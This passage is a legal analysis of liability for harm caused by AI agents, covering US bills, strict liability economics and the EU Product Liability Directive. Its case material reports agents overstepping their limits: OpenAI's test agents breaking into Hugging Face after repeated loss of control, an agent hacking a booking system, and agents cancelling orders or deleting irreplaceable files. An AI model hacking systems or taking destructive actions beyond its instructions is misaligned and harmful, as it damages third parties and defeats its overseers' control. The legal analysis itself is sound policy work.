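Hugging Face made a public demand instead of suing. Delangue asked OpenAI to release the records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against such attacks. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. The sum doesn't seem to be an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, so it is a poor guide to what a court would award. OpenAI later gave transcripts to METR and Redwood, but that isn't the public release Delangue wanted. No settlement between the companies is publicly known.

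In September, Fortune reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face. A sale wouldn't normally end Hugging Face's claim, but Nvidia might hesitate to sue OpenAI, one of its major customers.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

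California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and missed warnings before the July attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Anthropic's three cases partly support that complaint, though other companies' failures wouldn't make OpenAI's decisions any more careful. If California can prove that OpenAI lost control that many times, and the earlier incidents resembled this one, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

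Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Members of a US Senate subcommittee have also written to Sam Altman for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew OpenAI was behind it, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, but no criminal charge against OpenAI or its staff has become public.

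## United States bills on developer liability

Negligence law leaves victims to pay for any harm that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. Four American proposals would make developers pay for some of it, but they differ widely in which harms they cover and what a victim would have to prove.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the federal hacking law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act for people harmed by AI agents. The *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill from Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI as a product. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

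| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what harm | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | The developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards; or the operator knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
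| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm that their agents cause | That the agent caused harm, but not that the developer was careless | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and damage to property | A careless design or warning, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | In the Senate since September 2025 |
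| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes | That the model caused the catastrophe | Published in July 2026 for legislators to adopt |

Congress hasn't passed any of these bills. Any that are unfinished when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so Hawley will need a new partner for the AI LEAD Act.

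### Hacking that nobody ordered

The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's requirement that someone intended the unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. But the agents weren't employees, and Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the current statute.

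According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. OpenAI would easily meet the knowledge condition, since it was testing hacking ability at the time. A court would instead examine the safeguards, including the decision to restart the tests in July.

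"Should have known" is a negligence standard. Hawley himself has described a higher standard, under which AI firms are liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill creates crimes as well as civil claims, and Murphy wants executives to face prison. Legislatures don't often jail people for carelessness alone, so negligence seems much easier to justify as the standard for the civil claims than for the crimes.

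Operators would get more protection. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If that happened in the United States under this bill, the user would probably not be liable, because he didn't know the agent would do it, but the developer might be.

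Bailey doubts that changing the statute would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. Legislators would at least have to decide what counts as an AI agent. The program that Robert Tappan Morris released in the 1980s also broke into computers without further instructions, and it would be strange for a rule to cover a sophisticated program but not a simple one.

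The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help the caterer, whose pans disappeared from an order system that the agent was allowed to use. It is a little unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill yet. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have, whereas LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes plans to do so.

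### AI as a product

In his office's announcement of the AI LEAD Act, Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The bill would let a claimant sue a developer for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people who use or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

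Suppose the caterer used the bill to sue the company that built the refund agent. The bill would cover her financial injury, which the economic loss rule often keeps out of negligence and product liability claims. The company couldn't argue that cancelling orders was never part of its design, because the bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". It also couldn't rely on contract terms that unreasonably limited its liability.

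To prove careless design, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. She could easily show this here, because the agent already asked for confirmation before large payments and the engineers could have made it ask before cancellations too. It would be much harder to show how the model's developer should have trained it differently.

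The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the incident itself, if such incidents ordinarily result from a defect and nothing else was the sole cause. Lior told Axios that a court can similarly infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. An agent that cancels 260 orders when asked to process refunds is arguably comparable. But the bill provides for this inference only in claims for careless design. It doesn't explain how a claimant should prove a defect in a strict liability claim, where the developer can't defend itself by showing that it took "all possible care".

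The developer also wouldn't have to warn about a risk that is obvious to an ordinary user, and it wouldn't be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. Compliance with safety regulations would count in its favour but wouldn't be conclusive.

Two details could prevent the bill from applying to the incidents that made liability urgent. First, a claimant has to show that the product was defective or badly designed when the developer sold or distributed it. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a claim over that break-in might fail immediately. Second, only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals can sue, although the bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer". American courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being, so PocketOS might not be able to sue.

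As a deployer, the kitchen shop would be liable under the bill only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, and giving the agent a full staff login is neither. A court would have to dismiss the shop from the case as long as the developer was a party and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the shop could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. The caterer could probably still sue the shop under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

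### Liability without a defect

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The cost to developers would depend on the defences. If a developer could reduce the damages by pointing to its customer's careless setup, the shop's staff login would matter a lot. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

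LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended holding developers and deployers strictly liable only for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related cyberattacks. For other losses, Ohm would let consumers sue under an amended hacking law.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only after a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over 12 months. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and could collect full damages from any frontier developer involved in making the model. As in California, a developer couldn't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. The bill would exempt deployers, end users and universities, and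 would void contracts that make them cover the developer's liability.

The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability. The comparison fits a model that could help someone make a bioweapon better than one that approves refunds, so it makes sense to limit strict liability to catastrophes. None of the 2026 break-ins seems to have come close to these thresholds, and their victims would still have to rely on existing law.

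### What strict liability changes

Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer is negligent only if it left out a precaution that was worth its cost. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whether or not it left one out. The difference affects the developer's behavior as well as the victims.

Suppose a company supplies refund agents to 1,000 shops, whose customers lose $1 million a year because of the agents' mistakes. The company has three decisions to make:

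- It could make the agents ask for confirmation before cancelling an order. This would cost $300,000 a year and prevent $600,000 of losses.
- It could spend $500,000 on research into a safer design. There is an even chance that the research would prevent a further $300,000 of losses a year for five years, so on average it would prevent $750,000.
- It could stop supplying the 100 shops that cater for weddings and other events. Even with the confirmation step, the agent causes $2,200 of losses a year at each of these shops, and the company earns $700 from each.

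| Decision | Effect on the company under negligence | Effect under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Add the confirmation step | Spends $300,000 and avoids $600,000 in damages | The same |
| Pay for the research | Spends $500,000 and avoids nothing | Spends $500,000 and avoids $750,000 on average |
| Keep supplying an event shop | Earns $700 | Loses $1,500 |

The company adds the confirmation step under either rule, because leaving it out would be careless. A negligence rule then gives it no reason to reduce the remaining losses, because the customers bear them. A claimant could argue that failing to do the research was itself careless, but would then have to prove what the research would have found.

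Strict liability also affects how widely the company sells its agent. The company would have to charge event shops at least $1,500 more a year, and some shops would go back to handling refunds by hand. That isn't necessarily a loss to society, because a shop probably shouldn't use an agent that does $2,200 of damage a year if the agent isn't worth the higher price to the shop.

The example assumes that everyone who loses money claims it back. But few people would sue over a saucepan that arrived late, so either rule would give the company less reason to be careful than these figures suggest.

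### Weil's case for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts in negligence cases look at particular precautions and are badly placed to decide how much a developer should have spent on safety research, or whether it should have trained a model at all. He therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict liability for the harm it causes.

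But strict liability does little about a disaster that would cost more than the developer could pay, or that would leave no court to order payment. Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller incident shows that they risked such a disaster.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The developer could pay $100 billion at most, so its own expected cost is only $1 million. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that the same weakness causes a smaller incident, which ends up in court. To make up the missing $99 million, the punitive damages in that case would have to be:

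$99 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.98 billion

A developer facing such an award would have a strong reason to fix the weakness after the first sign of trouble, or preferably before. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a natural candidate for one.

The calculation depends on two unknown probabilities, one of which concerns a disaster that has never happened. The small incident must also share a cause with the large one. Otherwise, a developer could train its model to avoid the embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk.

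American law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for something like malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller incident had cost $20 million, that limit would permit about $180 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of what the formula requires. Legislatures can change the states' rules but not the constitutional limit, so a tax or a regulatory fine might be a more realistic way to charge developers for these risks.

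### Who can afford to be liable

Strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their products do, even though they rarely collect all the benefit. This is a particular problem for people who give software away. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for small developers, and its definition of a developer includes someone who codes an AI system for personal use. A volunteer who wrote a free agent program could face the same claims as OpenAI, with no revenue to pay them.

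The Future of Life Institute's computing threshold protects the volunteer but not a large company that releases a model's weights, the internal settings that let anyone run it. That company would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even those caused by a version someone else had modified. It couldn't recall the model or raise its price. This gives the company good reason to test thoroughly before release, but it's harder to justify liability for a danger that appeared only after a stranger retrained the model.

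Deployers can also become careless if someone else always pays. Restricting the refund agent's login might take the shop's administrator an hour, but an owner who knows the developer will cover any loss has less reason to request the change. The usual remedy is to reduce the developer's share of the damages when a deployer was at fault. Lior thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. The AI LEAD Act largely leaves the liability of careless deployers to state law.

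Some developers can't pay for all the harm their agents might cause. For example, a start-up with $5 million in assets might have an agent with a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up can lose only its $5 million, so its expected cost is $50,000. A $200,000 precaution that halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of harm on average but save the start-up only $25,000, so the start-up wouldn't take it, even under strict liability.

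Weil would require developers to carry insurance. An insurer responsible for the whole $100 million would charge for the whole risk, so the precaution would pay for itself through lower premiums. The AI LEAD Act would make the deployer pay instead. This gives deployers a reason to check whom they buy from, but a deployer such as a kitchen shop is not a good substitute for an insurer.

Insurers have been moving away from covering harm from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI in general business policies by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. Insurers price most risks from past claims, and there are few AI claims so far. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. If the law required insurance that nobody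 would sell, it would in effect ban the activity that had to be insured.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. It required operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and it capped what the industry has to pay. The cap made the risk insurable but leaves the public exposed to the largest losses, which are the ones Weil most wants developers to take into account. In *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), the American advocacy group ARI calls for more research on combining several approaches to liability.

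### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration supports liability in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as quoted by Stanciuc. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

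There is a good argument for making developers pay for harm rather than setting detailed rules for testing. Developers know more about their models than regulators do and, if liable, can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm. A detailed testing rule might be out of date within months.

But Bessent's description fits Trahan's bill better than existing law does. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, and the industry has few settled safety practices to judge a developer by. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

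Liability also works only after someone has been harmed, has found out who did it, and has decided to sue. Services Australia didn't know about the Medicare break-in for almost three months. A duty to report incidents would therefore make lawsuits more effective, and it would require a new rule.

Hawley's bills have put him at odds with much of his party. At the September hearing, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

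### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

The bills mostly assume that a claimant can find a developer to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a way of sorting AI systems that includes those with nobody behind them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that they borrowed it from medieval English law on animals. People tolerated foxes, set out to kill wolves, and kept dogs for hunting and protection, and the law regulated dangerous dogs through their owners.

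The researchers ask how risky a system is and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's business chatbot, which said restaurants could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and modified, and that gives bad coding advice |
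| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents without meaningful oversight |

A Pomeranian's owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but they still have an owner who can be liable. For foxes, the law would mostly apply when a creator had shared something malicious or been extremely careless.

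The traditional common law on dog bites also offers a way to think about what developers know. An owner was strictly liable for a bite only after learning that the dog was dangerous, which lawyers call the one-bite rule. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, makes a similar argument to Johnson, saying that the first AI company whose agents hacked someone could claim it didn't know they might, but that no company can claim this after the second, third or fourth time.

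The categories work less well when a system's known owner has lost control of it. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, because the agents surprised their makers. But OpenAI soon acknowledged that the agents were its own, so they count as pit bulls when deciding who pays.

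## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Congress is still debating strict liability for AI, but the EU has already adopted a version of it for all software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text started a day later, until the EU corrected it in May.)

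An agent that was already on sale stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. Suppose a company launched a shopping assistant in 2025 that could only recommend products, and an update in 2027 lets it spend money. If the company's first risk assessment didn't cover spending and the change creates a new hazard, the updated assistant probably counts as a new product.

Each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, as of August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany has since finished too, with a law its parliament adopted in October. Austria's government still hadn't sent a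 bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, claimants there generally can't rely on the Directive itself when they sue a private company. Courts must read existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a claimant may be able to sue the state for its delay. Still, someone in Vienna could have a weaker claim in January than someone in Munich with the same loss.

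### What counts as a product

The Directive lists software as a product, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the text, mention AI systems. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the supplier's servers.

Information isn't a product, though. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, it would be hard to say whether the software or the information caused the harm. The question is easier for an agent that deletes a file, because the software does the damage directly.

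The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent program is therefore not liable under the Directive, but could be liable under the AI LEAD Act. A company that builds the volunteer's program into a product it sells is liable for the program's defects. Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses that data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

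### Photographs and a database

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that frees up space in online storage. The Brandts, a family in Hamburg, ask it to bring their account under its limit. The agent finds a folder called "Old backup", assumes that the 14,000 photographs in it are duplicates, and deletes them. It then empties the bin, because files there still count towards the limit. The family had no other copies. A joinery company with 12 employees gives the same agent the same instruction. The agent finds a folder with the same name, makes the same assumption and deletes the company's customer database.

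The Directive covers only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

The Brandts' photographs fall into the third group. If a specialist recovers them for €2,400, the family can claim that sum. If the family had kept another copy, they would have no financial loss to claim. The Directive overrides any contract term that caps the manufacturer's liability.

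The Brandts might receive less if nobody can recover the photographs than if a specialist can. Family pictures have no market price, and the Directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. German law generally doesn't compensate for sentimental value.

The joinery company can't claim because the Directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings. The Directive also doesn't cover professional data, and the lost orders are pure economic loss, which isn't enough for a claim. A self-employed joiner is a natural person but still couldn't claim for professional data or lost orders. The Directive excludes data used even partly for work, but it covers property used for both work and private purposes. If a dangerous product burns a laptop that a joiner uses for both work and family photographs, the joiner can claim for the laptop but not for any file used in the business.

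The European Union's stated reasons for excluding business losses are to protect individuals and to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A business can also protect itself with backups and insurance, as PocketOS could have, but it will often lose far more than a family. If the same mistake cost 1,000 families €2,000 each and 200 businesses €100,000 each, the Directive would make the manufacturer pay only €2 million of the €22 million total. A €5 million safeguard that prevented all of these losses would be well worth having, but liability under the Directive alone wouldn't give the manufacturer enough financial reason to add it.

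PocketOS would be in the joinery company's position. So would the caterer who lost her pans, since nothing she owned was damaged. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), discussing agents that handle money, explains that the Directive doesn't cover lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

### Whom the family can sue

The first party the Brandts can sue is the manufacturer, which includes both the company that developed the agent and any company that sells it under its own brand. If the agent runs on another company's model, the model is a component, and the family can also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Either company may then have to pay the whole amount and recover a share from the other. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the agent's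 builder let it empty the bin without asking.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can sue a business that stores and dispatches the product. Nobody stores or dispatches an agent that a customer opens in a browser, so the Brandts might have to sue an American company directly. A distributor can also be liable if it doesn't identify a responsible business in the EU within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if it made the product look like its own.

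The list doesn't include deployers. In the refund case, the kitchen shop wouldn't be liable under the Directive for giving its agent a full staff login, unless it had substantially modified the agent and put the modified version into service. The manufacturer couldn't reduce what it owed an injured customer by pointing to the shop's carelessness. It could only try to recover some of the money from the shop afterwards under national law. But the injured person's own fault can reduce the claim. The manufacturer might argue that the Brandts should have kept a second copy or installed an update that would have prevented the loss.

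### How a plan can be a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the Brandts or the manufacturer expected, and a product can be defective even if no one wrote the harmful step. The test is therefore much easier to apply to an agent's plan than a rule that requires a faulty line of code.

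The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, connected products, and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". Many agents save notes about earlier jobs or install new tools, even when the underlying model stays fixed. A manufacturer might argue that an agent with a fixed model doesn't learn. But if the storage agent had recorded in March that the family let it delete an old backup, and relied on that note in June, it would have learned in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether the agent learns isn't decisive, because an agent with no memory can still be unsafe.

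One recital goes further and states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Read alone, this suggests that the plan to delete the photographs is itself the defect, and that the family does not need to show anything else.

Unlike the recitals, the Directive's articles are binding, and they fit better with treating the plan as evidence of a defect than as the defect itself. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and a causal link between them. If the plan were the defect, every harmful plan would prove all three, and courts would not need the test of expected safety. The articles also let a court presume a defect from an obvious malfunction and let the manufacturer rebut that presumption, which would make little sense if the malfunction were itself the defect.

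On this reading, the defect is the agent's readiness to delete files permanently without asking, or without checking that another copy exists. The agent had this defect when the Brandts bought it, although it made the plan later. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Boston Scientific* (2015), holding that a pacemaker could be defective because it belonged to a series with an abnormal risk of failure, even if nobody had shown that the particular device was faulty.

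A claimant could make a decent counterargument from the recitals' example of a glass bottle that explodes. The maker can't escape liability by showing that a million other bottles didn't explode, because the one that did was faulty. The claimant could say that each run of an agent is like a separate bottle. However, the bottle that exploded differed from the others, whereas every customer of the storage agent uses the same software.

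The manufacturer might show that its agent deleted irreplaceable files in only 20 of 10 million clean-ups. If each clean-up is a separate item, those 20 customers win automatically. Otherwise the court has to decide whether a risk of 1 in 500,000 is acceptable. The Brandts would probably still win, because asking the family one question would have prevented a permanent loss. The manufacturer would have a much better case if the agent had shown them the photographs before deleting them and kept deleted files for 30 days.

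### Defects that appear later or that nobody could find

A manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. A kettle maker can use this defence when a repair shop damages the wiring. The maker of an AI agent usually can't, because the defence doesn't cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, and nearly every company that runs an agent on its own servers can. If an update in June makes the storage agent more willing to delete files, the company is liable for defects in the June version.

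The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. The company has to prove this for the whole time the product was under its control, so it can lose the defence if researchers or other customers find the problem during that time.

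The success of this defence depends heavily on how a court describes the defect. Nobody could have discovered in advance that the agent would mistake the Brandts' folder for a duplicate and then empty the bin to meet a storage limit. If that plan were the defect, the manufacturer might well succeed. But people already know that agents sometimes delete things without checking, as PocketOS found. If the court treats the plan as evidence of a broader defect, claimants have more to prove at first, but the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

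Member states can limit or exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A manufacturer whose product fails in a truly new way could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

### Proving it

The Brandts know their photographs are gone, but the manufacturer has the test results and the complaints from other customers. If the family presents enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also order the company to compile that evidence and present it in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence includes several million lines of logs. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence, such as the instructions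 the family gave the agent.

The Brandts still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the European Union's rules let a court presume some of this:

| What the family shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer didn't disclose evidence it had to disclose | That the agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | That the agent was defective |
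| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | That the agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is both difficult to prove and likely |

The second of these includes failure to build in legally required logging. The third is less helpful in cases involving agents. An exploding bottle has clearly malfunctioned, but the storage agent was supposed to delete files, so the manufacturer will say that it worked and made a bad choice.

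The last presumption best fits cases involving AI agents. Courts must consider technical complexity, and the recitals mention machine learning and cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The Brandts wouldn't have to give that explanation, or even explain why it is difficult. But they would have to show that a defect was likely, for example with reports from other customers that the agent had deleted their only copies. The manufacturer could then rebut the presumption, perhaps with a log showing that the agent had warned the Brandts and that they had told it to continue.

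Courts will have to decide what counts as excessively difficult. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, and that this may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive. It was meant for claims based on somebody's fault, which the new product rules don't cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a "presumption of causality" that defendants could rebut.

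Under the presumption, a court could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's output. The claimant would first have had to prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For AI systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link between the carelessness and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

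In the refund case, the caterer would still have had to prove that the shop was careless to give its agent a full staff login. But the shop would have found it harder to argue that the agent's unpredictable choice broke the causal link between the login and her missing pans. The proposal also allowed claims by companies and against deployers, so the joinery company could have used it against an IT contractor who had set up the storage agent badly.

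The proposal wouldn't have helped victims if nobody had been careless, and it left each country to decide whether they could recover purely financial losses. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for a much stronger rule, strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. Withdrawing the proposal therefore deprived victims of help with a difficult question of proof, mainly in claims that the Product Liability Directive excludes, but it didn't take away a general right to compensation.

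The Commission decided to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 because the parties couldn't agree and many people wanted simpler digital rules, as Sasdelli explains in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. That May, a European Parliament committee called such a law premature and unnecessary, and the withdrawal became official in October.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October parliamentary debate in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has also said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe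 Ready for Advanced AI?*. But the Act mostly sets duties for companies before any harm occurs, and it doesn't give victims a right to compensation.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. This would fill a gap that supporters of the old proposal seldom discussed. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time. The Brandts might have no claim under the Directive if an unreleased model, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, escaped from a test on American servers and deleted their photographs.

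### Whether software is a product in American courts

The Directive defines software as a product, but American claimants may have to argue that it is one. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, though it includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a formula New Jersey used to assess defendants before trial wasn't a product under that state's law.

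A federal judge in Florida took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging, among other things, that the app was defective because it didn't properly check users' ages and gave them no adequate way to report problems.

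In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also allowed a product liability claim against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The ruling decided only whether Garcia's allegations could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

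Conway's distinction resembles the EU's exclusion of information, and it works reasonably well for agents. Leaving out an age check is a design choice made by people at the company, and so is letting an agent delete files without asking for confirmation. If the Brandts lived in Florida, they could describe their complaint that way and cite *Garcia*, but another judge wouldn't have to follow it. They would also have to persuade the court that their photographs counted as property, or the economic loss rule could defeat the claim.

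## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The Product Liability Directive does not cover deployers, but the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives them many duties if they use AI for purposes it treats as high-risk, such as hiring.

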